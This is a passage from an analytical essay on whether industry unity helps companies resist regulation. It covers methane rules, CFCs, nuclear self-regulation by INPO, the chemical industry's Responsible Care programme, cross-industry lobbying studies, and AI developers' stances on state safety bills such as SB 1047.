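Some executives who opposed the rules accused the large companies that supported them of trying to raise rivals' costs, or "culling the herd". People at those companies denied it, as would be expected, and the motive is hard to rule out. But the large companies also had a plausible worry about the future market for gas, and several said so publicly at the time.

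Under Biden, the API itself declared support for federal methane regulation. Democrats controlled Congress and could restore the rules with a simple majority, so the industry stopped trying to block them and tried to shape their details.

### What keeps companies in line

Interviewees described penalties for breaking ranks. Chief executives telephoned one another to complain. Trade associations could leave a dissenting company out of the discussions where the industry settled its position. Companies also need those discussions for taxes, drilling permits and much else, so a company that supported one rule could lose influence on many other subjects. An executive whose company privately favoured the Obama rules recalled, "We weren't going to take on API." Another, whose company did speak out later, thought it had suffered as a result.

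These penalties are mild compared with losing hospital privileges, and they work only on companies that expect to need their allies again. But they kept the oil industry publicly united as long as outside pressure was weak. Under Trump, politicians added penalties of their own. Some companies privately told his administration that they opposed the rollback but said nothing in public.

Public unity can therefore conceal a lot of private disagreement. But the interviews took place years after most of the decisions, and executives may have remembered their motives as more principled than they were. Drahos also points out that companies that supported some federal regulation did not necessarily support strict regulation, and he could not tell how strict a rule they would have accepted.

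The effect on policy was small. Trump's EPA removed the rules even though the country's largest oil company had asked it not to, much as the administration overrode Ford and Honda on car emissions. Congress restored the rules after an election.

Division may have mattered more in 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied mainly on subsidies for cleaner energy. According to Trellis' *Political heavyweight or yesterday's voice?*, written by a former vice-president of the API, conservative senators wanted the association to fight harder, but its opposition was muted because members such as Chevron and ExxonMobil expected to gain from subsidies for hydrogen and carbon capture. This is one insider's account, and the Democrats passed the law without any Republican votes. Still, a subsidy gives a company a much better reason to break with its allies than a limit does.

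### Why DuPont's industry followed and BP's did not

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so an agreement among them and their governments covered most of it. Thousands of companies produce oil, gas and coal, and thousands more burn them. If BP had stopped selling petrol in 1997, drivers would have bought it from Exxon.

CFC producers could also make the replacement. Manufacturers could still sell refrigerators with a more expensive coolant, because the coolant was a small part of the price. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales and 0.5 percent of Hoechst's, so the change did not threaten either company's survival, whereas oil and gas were nearly all of BP's business. The main replacements for coal were gas, nuclear, wind and solar power, which mining companies had no particular skill in producing. Among fossil fuel problems, methane leaks are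 the exception that resembles the CFC case, because a company can repair a pipe, sell the gas it saves and stay in the same business.

Like Honda's engine, DuPont's statement that substitutes could be ready in five years made it hard for other producers to claim that the rule was impossible to meet, and customers began planning to do without CFCs. In his speech, Browne stated BP's view of climate change but said nothing new about how to replace oil.

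A later case in the chemical industry partly tests this explanation. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. By the 2010s, Honeywell and Chemours, a company spun off from DuPont, had patented replacements for HFCs too. Both companies supported a law to cut American HFC production and use by 85 percent, as did the old Alliance, under a new name. Congress passed the law in December 2020 in a large spending bill, and President Trump, who had rolled back the methane rules four months earlier, signed it.

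## Self-regulation by nuclear operators and chemical companies

CFC producers used their association to influence laws. Cohesion could also make the public safer if members follow their own safety rules, as molecular biologists did after Asilomar. Two American industries tried self-regulation after disasters. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. INPO had much more control over its members than Responsible Care did.

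### How the nuclear institute inspects and grades plants

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and that a federal regulator also impose strict ones. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators had barely worked together on safety. The standard account is Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told him that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident gave the companies a common interest, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

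The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in 2010, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two more at the site, and took a week or two to write and review its report.

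The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, but did not publish the grades. About 40 percent of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut down the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

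The grades also affected what the companies paid for insurance. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covered plant damage and lost output. It could look at the grades, and it charged less for plants that did well. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was as good, and would probably have lost its cover. Few trade associations can apply a selective incentive this strong, and no company had ever left INPO.

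INPO had about 400 employees and a 2010 budget of $99 million, which the companies paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire experts whom a government agency would have struggled to afford. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether inspectors could be impartial when the industry paid them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, carried out its own inspections. INPO met NRC officials four times a year to discuss trends, and if it found serious problems, it told them which plant was involved.

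### Peach Bottom

INPO earned its reputation at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response.

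The NRC was no more successful at first. In 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for many errors by its operators, and wrote to its chief executive about their complacency.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it gave the company an order to shut down, within 36 hours, the one reactor still running. Night-shift operators had been falling asleep for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time. The National Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) attributes it to what the agency found after the tip.

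INPO had more influence once the reactors had stopped. When the company submitted a plan to restart them, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company in January 1988 about Peach Bottom's "serious performance problems", and INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote in his covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

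The NRC approved a restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in the agency's history.

INPO pressed the company that ran Peach Bottom for more than two years without getting what it wanted, and the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant. People in the industry took the case as proof of INPO's clout, but it is better evidence that INPO and the NRC were effective together. The case may make INPO look weaker than it was, because its successes were usually private. Jim Ellis, INPO's head in 2010, testified that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they fixed safety problems.

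### Safety figures since the 1980s

Ellis also gave figures for the industry's improvement, which World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported:

| | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the maximum possible | about 63% | about 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | about 7 | 0 for the average reactor |
| Routine radiation exposure of workers | six times the 2010 level | |

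These are the industry's own figures, but the changes are too large to dismiss. The figures describe everyday operation, though, and severe accidents are so rare that no one can directly measure whether they have become less likely.

Nobody has measured how much of the improvement was due to INPO, and doing so would be hard because every company took part, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC, the insurers and the federal workplace safety agency were inspecting the same plants. Companies had a strong financial reason to run their reactors well, since each unplanned shutdown meant buying electricity elsewhere. Their staff also gained experience each year. INPO probably helped, because it spread good practice among plants whose operators had previously kept to themselves.

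### Responsible Care

Researchers could evaluate the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, more rigorously because most American chemical companies never joined it. Canadian producers launched it in 1985, the year after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

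The association's main worry was public opinion. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public or government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

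The association's members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output, and all had to adopt the programme. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required companies to have pollution programmes but did not specify how much pollution they had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

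Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any by the time of the study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lenient approach was partly due to antitrust law, which limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

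Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report to an Australian research council, identified a collective action problem in the programme, in that companies could free-ride on the industry's better reputation. In 1992 an American campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 10 percent answered all nine.

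### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. They matched it with employment records for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, and followed the plants until 1996.

Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers a federal emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

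Members were larger and better known than non-members. They also polluted more for their size and type of production, which suggests that companies with a bad record had the most to gain from joining. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual variation in companies' yearly results. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. Their data therefore give good reason to doubt that members improved faster, but only weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

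Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve non-members than members, by directing campaigners' and officials' attention to companies that had not joined. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully.

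The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this study had not properly accounted for which companies join. If companies join because they expect trouble in cutting pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. The economists also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in some years, because a factory whose output fell by 20 percent might report the ratio to the previous year's output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

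They dealt with the first problem by looking at why a plant's owner had joined. Suppose political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If plants like that do no better than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme is probably not reducing pollution. The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

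In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that a company's membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised its plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

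That figure depends heavily on statistical adjustments. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis and no clear effect in others. Before any adjustment, the draft reports, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year and non-members' by 2.6 percent. Neither study found that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but it would be unwise to conclude that it made pollution worse.

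### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Pairing members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

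Companies have more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and makes the news, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. A company might therefore have followed the association's safety advice without any threat of punishment.

The benefit seems to have faded. In the conference paper *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the rest of the industry may have caught up. By then, all chemical companies had to follow a 1992 federal rule on process safety.

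Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that an official of the association defended the programme against King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to have an outside auditor certify their management systems, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, so the introduction of third-party certification was a partial test of their theory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third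 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

The auditors provided only half of what King and Lenox had in mind. They came from outside, but they certified a company's procedures, which it can follow carefully without reducing its emissions. Unlike the NRC, they also had no power to close a plant.

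### Why INPO had more control over its members

Four differences between the industries could explain the results.

In both industries, one company's mistakes hurt the reputation of the others, but the nuclear companies had more to lose. Another meltdown could have led the government to close every reactor, while nobody proposed to close every chemical plant after Bhopal. A chemical company could also protect the industry's image without cutting pollution, since most people could not tell how much each company emitted.

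In the 1980s most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, at prices set by state regulators, so they could lend their best engineers to one another without losing customers. Sharing was harder for chemical manufacturers, which competed for the same customers and could treat a cleaner process as a trade secret. The voluntary bodies that AI developers have founded face the same difficulty. Many states later opened electricity generation to competition, but INPO was still inspecting every plant in 2010, so monopoly may have mattered more for starting self-regulation than for keeping it going.

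Performance was easier to see in the nuclear industry than in the chemical industry. INPO's inspectors watched operators at work, and the chief executives heard every plant's grade. Nuclear plants were also more alike than chemical plants, so a grade meant much the same thing everywhere. The chemical association relied on companies' reports about themselves. Emissions data were public, but King and Lenox needed elaborate statistics to make a fair comparison, which few journalists or neighbours could have done.

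The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up the nuclear industry's self-regulation. It could close a plant, and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could tell it where to look for problems. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical association could only expel a company, which would have left it in the same position as the many manufacturers that had never joined.

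The nuclear and chemical industries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which condition matters most. The Peach Bottom case helps a little, because the company's reputation, its customers and INPO's inspections were much the same in 1988 as in 1985, but the regulator had intervened in between.

Coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, is a similar case. Electricity companies that had opposed regulation offered a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA stepped back from regulating, according to the National Commission. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority also runs nuclear reactors, which INPO and the NRC were checking, but only a voluntary plan covered its ash.

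### Effects on regulation

INPO worked alongside government regulation. The commission on Three Mile Island had asked for both industry self-regulation and government regulation, and the NRC kept its power to inspect, fine and close plants. INPO did not lobby, and Ellis testified that it was legally barred from acting as an advocate for nuclear power.

Self-regulation may still have made the regulator less strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, so it had not given up regulating altogether. But when an industry inspects itself thoroughly, its regulator has an argument for requiring less of it, and it would be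 hard to trace rules that the NRC decided not to write.

Chemical companies had a clearer motive for avoiding regulation. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the industry started its Responsible Care programme to "head off an avalanche of regulation", though he admired what the programme became. Givel, drawing on the industry association's internal documents, called it a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

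If that was the aim, it largely failed. The process safety rule of 1992 came four years after the association adopted the programme, and the Clean Air Act required the EPA to set strict technology standards for hazardous air pollutants from chemical plants. By 2002 the association itself recognised that federal rules had caught up with Responsible Care. The programme might have softened some of those rules or delayed others, but the evaluations measured pollution and accidents, not its effect on legislation.

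## What studies across many industries find

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because they had data on thousands of chemical plants. Other economists and political scientists have studied political influence in a similar way, by comparing dozens or hundreds of industries. Most wanted to test Olson's theory that groups with a few large members organise more easily. Nearly all their studies measured concentration, and only a few measured cohesion.

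Researchers also needed a measure of political activity, which in the United States was usually money from political action committees (PACs). Companies set up these committees to collect donations from executives and shareholders and pass them on to candidates.

### Concentration and political activity

Russell Pittman, an economist in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that concentration would affect political donations only in industries with something to gain or lose from the government. His 1977 study of donations to President Nixon's re-election committee supported this. He repeated the test in *Rent-seeking and market structure* (Pittman, 1988) on 584 large American firms, using their PACs' donations in the 1980 election. He called an industry concentrated if its four largest firms had more than 40 percent of the market. His list of regulated industries included those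 that spent over 5 percent of their capital budgets on pollution control.

The average firm gave $32,280. In concentrated industries, federal regulation raised a firm's predicted contribution by $40,794. In other industries the increase was $19,095, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Pittman concluded that companies respond to what is at stake only if their industry is concentrated.

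His figures are less decisive than that. The two estimates differ by roughly $22,000, but their standard errors are about $11,000 and $13,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When he moved the dividing line from 40 to 50 percent, he found a clear effect of regulation in unconcentrated industries as well.

In 1991, Grier, Munger and Roberts studied the share of firms in each industry that had a PAC. According to Damania's *Polluters and collective action*, this share rose with concentration until the four largest firms had about 45 percent of the market, and then fell. Grier and his colleagues suggested that firms in very concentrated industries already control their markets and need less help from the government. In their 1994 study, which covered 124 industries and the elections from 1978 to 1986, concentration affected whether firms contributed but not how much, and the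 turning point was about 70 percent.

A turning point that moves so far probably depends a lot on the sample. The explanation also suits tariffs and subsidies better than safety rules, because market power lets a company raise prices without the government's help but does not exempt it from a limit on exhaust fumes.

PAC money is only a small part of what companies spend on politics, so the early studies might have missed an effect on other political spending. Hansen, Mitchell and Drope (2005), in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action*, checked this with data on the 1,000 largest American companies and the largest foreign investors in the United States. They counted PAC contributions, donations to political parties and lobbying expenses in 1999 and 2000, and tried several definitions of each company's market. Concentration still explained very little. They also reviewed 15 earlier studies,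 none of which had found that concentration had a consistent effect on the political activity of individual firms.

Hansen and colleagues thought that Olson's theory did badly because companies often lobby for themselves. An aircraft maker that wins a government contract gets the whole benefit, so it has no reason to free-ride, however many competitors it has. Lobbying is the activity best suited to winning favours for one company, and companies that lobbied spent over $1 million each on average, several times what the typical donor gave to parties or candidates. Lobbying budgets are therefore an unreliable sign of joint resistance, because the totals do not separate a campaign against a safety rule from a bid for a contract.

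The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys give much the same result outside the United States. Interviewers asked managers whether their firm had lobbied the government in the past two years and whether it belonged to a business association. The answers cover 29,000 to 48,000 firms in 52 to 74 countries, depending on the question. Researchers can compare them with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly, 0.25 for four equal firms and 0.025 for forty.

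The result of such a comparison can depend on which other characteristics of firms and countries it controls for. An analysis that tried 4,096 combinations of these characteristics found no reliable link between concentration and either lobbying or association membership. Most of the estimates for lobbying were in the direction Olson would expect, but they were small and imprecise. Most of those for association membership were in the opposite direction. Larger and older firms were more likely to lobby and to join. A yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of lobbying because a firm that telephoned an official once counts the same as one that paid for a national campaign.

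Association budgets are closer to what Olson had in mind, since they pay for joint work. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, found that American associations in more concentrated industries have slightly larger budgets. Doubling the Herfindahl index goes with a budget about 8 percent larger.

### Concentration and success

Companies can spend heavily on politics and still lose, so Esty and Caves tried in 1983 to measure political success separately from activity. Pittman reports that they found concentrated industries were more active but not more successful. Hansen and colleagues describe the study as finding the opposite, that concentration affected legislative outcomes but not activity. Pittman's account is probably more reliable, because he had asked Caves about the study. The sample included only 35 industries, nearly all of them politically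 active, which made it hard to see what distinguished active industries from inactive ones.

Success is also easier to measure in taxes and tariffs than in safety. Salamon and Siegfried, for example, measured it by federal corporate income taxes and state excise taxes. The most relevant exception is Magat, Krupnick and Harrington's 1986 study of Environmental Protection Agency rules. They rejected the hypothesis that an industry's concentration explained how the agency treated it.

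*Industry Size and Regulation* (Law and McLaughlin, 2021) is a more recent study that covers regulation of every kind. It uses a database from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The centre's software counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in state regulations as restrictions and estimates which industries each one applies to. The data cover 81 industries in 44 states and the District of Columbia in 2020. California averaged 3,537 restrictions per industry, compared with 177 in South Dakota.

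Law and McLaughlin found that larger industries faced more restrictions. After allowing for differences between states and between industries, a workforce 10 percent larger was associated with about 0.5 percent more restrictions. They suggest that the fixed cost of setting up a body of rules is easier to justify for a big industry, and that big industries attract more public attention. Stigler had also expected large industries to provoke more opposition.

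The data showed no link between restrictions and how concentrated an industry's workers were in large establishments. This is weaker evidence against an effect of market concentration than it may seem, because an establishment is a single workplace, not a whole company. A chain that owns 500 small shops might dominate its market but would appear in these data as 500 small establishments. Measuring restrictions by counting words also gives a ban on a product the same weight as a requirement to file a form.

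### When the whole of business agrees

The political scientist Mark Smith studied agreement among businesses directly in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He looked at issues before Congress since the Second World War on which American businesses took the same side, identifying them largely from the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce. He found that business lost in Congress on these issues unless the public supported it.

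Smith attributes this to salience. Companies in different industries agree only when an issue affects nearly all of them, such as tax rates, air pollution or product liability. These issues also affect many voters, so they receive more news coverage than most. Legislators then worry about the next election and pay more attention to what their constituents want. Unity and defeat can therefore occur together without unity causing the defeat, because both result from how many people the issue affects.

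This fits the fight over the 1966 car safety law, which a united industry lost once the public was paying attention. It also suggests that business does better by changing public opinion than by lobbying against it. Smith argues that companies have most influence when they work with organisations such as think tanks to shape what Americans believe. The American Medical Association took a similar approach in 1950, when it spent most of its money on persuading patients.

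Smith's finding applies less well to a technical rule that affects one industry, because Smith's evidence does not cover such rules. For example, all the makers of a chemical might oppose a new testing requirement that other businesses and most voters have never heard of. Olson would expect cohesion to help an industry most in that situation.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and his colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on. This gave them 98 issues, many of them obscure, which they followed for about four years. The money and staff on each side were only weakly related to who won, partly because rich and poor organisations were often allies. Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage, and on most of the issues policy did not change.

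An industry that opposes a new safety rule is usually defending existing policy, so it would win most of the time even if its cohesion made no difference. A single victory by a united industry is therefore weak evidence that cohesion helps. Testing that requires comparing how often united and divided industries defeat new rules.

### Which industries get help from other businesses

An industry facing a new rule can also look for allies in other industries. In *Capital United?*, Pagliari and Young (2015) studied how often this happens. They collected 19,597 letters that companies and other groups sent to regulators in 630 public consultations between 1998 and 2013. The consultations covered finance, energy, pharmaceuticals, agriculture and telecommunications, mostly in English-speaking countries and the European Union.

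Pagliari and Young looked at how many of the letters came from businesses outside the regulated industry. For a random sample of consultations, they also read letters from the regulated industry and from outside businesses, and recorded whether each asked for a stricter rule, a weaker one or no change. They considered business united if many outside businesses wrote and wanted what the regulated industry wanted.

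Finance received the most support, with energy close behind. Outsiders mostly agreed with drug companies too, but few of them wrote in. Pagliari and Young argue that finance drew support because nearly every company needs credit, so a manufacturer may fear that a rule for banks will make its own loans more expensive. The same reasoning applies to energy. It would also explain why companies that used CFCs but didn't make them joined DuPont's alliance in 1980.

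Industries received about as much support from other businesses in years when newspapers wrote a lot about regulating them as in quieter years. This suggests that Smith's link between unity and salience may not hold within a single industry, though it doesn't contradict him, because he compared individual issues. Pagliari and Young studied which industries get allies but did not check whether the regulators gave way, so their study doesn't show whether the allies help.

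### Whom an association speaks for

Smith treated the Chamber of Commerce as a guide to what business wanted, and most studies of business unity must rely on associations in some way. Political scientists have often assumed that an association stays silent when its members disagree. Egerod and colleagues used tax filings from 1,695 American business associations between 2010 and 2020 to examine who runs them.

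Most of the associations are democratic on paper. Roughly three-quarters of the 112 whose governing documents were obtained gave every regular member an equal vote, and only about a tenth gave more votes to members that were larger or paid more. But 87 percent of the associations with data on fees charged some members more than others, and the highest fee was typically nearly four times the lowest.

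Board seats are distributed even more unequally. Companies with a seat on an association's board had, on average, more than eight times the assets of other companies in their industry, and were about 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. These figures cover only publicly listed companies, so they leave out the small private firms that make up much of many associations' membership.

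Egerod and colleagues examined whether large companies on an association's board change what the association does. After a company that lobbied joined the board, the association became slightly more likely to lobby too, but mainly when the new company was large and the same companies stayed on the board for years. The new board member did not necessarily cause the change, because an association that already planned to lobby may have recruited an experienced company to help.

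An association can also become more united by removing members. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented large American financial companies, changed its rules so that only Visa, Mastercard and banks with assets of $25 billion or more could belong. This forced out 37 companies, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the Roundtable's chairman. The remaining members had more in common, but the Roundtable now spoke for a smaller part of the industry.

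Even the Chamber of Commerce sometimes acted before its members had agreed. Early in 1962 its board passed an emergency resolution that let its representatives support most of President Kennedy's trade bill in Congress. Under the Chamber's rules, the resolution was binding only until the members could vote on it at their annual meeting. A researcher who counted testimony given under this resolution as the view of American business would have been relying on the board's decision, not a vote of the members.

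### When the threat of regulation creates unity

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all these comparisons. If cohesion helps industries avoid rules, cohesive industries should face fewer of them. But companies also join forces in response to threats of regulation, as carmakers did over smog and nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. The industries under the greatest threat may therefore be both the most united and the most regulated, and a simple comparison would make unity look ineffective.

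Damania has a more precise argument for why regulation makes joint action easier. Suppose a company can save $5 million by leaving its competitors to pay for lobbying on tariffs, but will later lose $4 million because the joint effort collapses. The company will free-ride, since it gains more than it loses. Now suppose the same companies also lobby together on pollution, where free-riding would save $2 million and cost $6 million. If the others respond to free-riding on either issue by ending cooperation on both, a company that free-rides saves at most $7 million and loses $10 million, so it will pay its share on both issues.

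On this argument, polluting industries should be better at joint lobbying because they have one more thing to lobby about. Damania found that American manufacturing industries with higher pollution-control costs made larger PAC contributions. The same pressure kept some oil companies quiet about methane, because they needed their association's help with taxes and drilling permits. But the manufacturing industries may have contributed more only because they had more at stake.

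The problem also affects spending figures. *The Business of America is Lobbying* (2012) points out that companies that lobby in response to threats probably have less influence than those that lobby for changes they want. Between 1998 and 2008, American lobbying spending rose 77 percent after inflation, while the number of bills in Congress rose 43 percent and the number of final federal regulations fell 22 percent. Threats from government could explain all of the growth in spending only if they had become more serious as well as more numerous.

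Defeat can also destroy unity, as when General Motors abandoned its allies in the lawsuit against California after the 2020 election. Studies of industries at a single moment, such as Pittman's and Law and McLaughlin's, cannot show whether disunity or defeat came first.

### Famous cases and rules that nobody proposed

The histories of doctors, carmakers and cigarette companies show the order of events, but they are not a random sample. Historians write about large and dramatic fights, and a fight usually becomes large because the industry was strong enough to resist and the public cared enough to keep pressing. Suppose united industries had 100 fights, won the 90 that got little attention and lost the 10 that reached the front pages; a reader who knew only about those 10 would conclude that unity never works.

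Court cases also distort the record. The cigarette companies' 1953 agreement is well documented because governments sued and obtained their files. Industries that cooperated just as closely but never faced a lawsuit may look divided, or may not appear in the literature at all.

Large samples avoid some of this, but the concentration studies rely on a measure that often fails to capture cohesion. A handful of companies made nearly all American cigarettes both in 1953, when they acted together, and in 2009, when they were openly divided, so a measure of concentration would have barely changed. The lack of a link between concentration and success is therefore weak evidence about cohesion, though fairly good evidence against assuming that a few large firms will automatically act together.

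Rules that nobody proposed are the hardest to study. An essay in The Public Interest contrasts the view that business is an interest group that competes with others and sometimes loses with the view that it has a privileged position that lets it define what the public debates. If the second view is right, the strongest industries would rarely appear in studies of bills, letters or lobbying, because officials would not have proposed anything for them to oppose. Even Baumgartner's 98 issues included only those that somebody was already lobbying on.

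Counting existing rules avoids part of this problem, because an industry that had deterred proposals would have fewer rules than others of its size. Law and McLaughlin did not find fewer rules in industries dominated by large workplaces. Nobody has made the same comparison using a direct measure of cohesion.

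## AI developers and the state safety laws of 2024 to 2026

State AI safety bills are a more direct test of industry cohesion than most evidence, because the same few companies have declared their positions on a series of similar bills. The bills mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

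The AI industry is concentrated but not very cohesive. Its trade associations also represent many other technology companies and have little power over the frontier developers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill even though the trade association TechNet criticised it, and neither company faced a visible penalty.

### California's vetoed bill of 2024

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they did not.

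OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and several Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic disliked the first version, partly because the state could have sued a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators narrowed that power and dropped plans for a new agency. In August 2024 Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Musk supported the bill, and so did some employees of the companies that opposed it.

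The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one used for sensitive decisions might be just as dangerous.

AI developers were unevenly divided over SB 1047. Three of the largest opposed it, and Anthropic's support was lukewarm. The veto could mean that division within an industry does little to help a bill become law, or that developers were not divided enough in this case.

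### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to require such disclosure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and a similar New York bill both left out SB 1047's liability rules.

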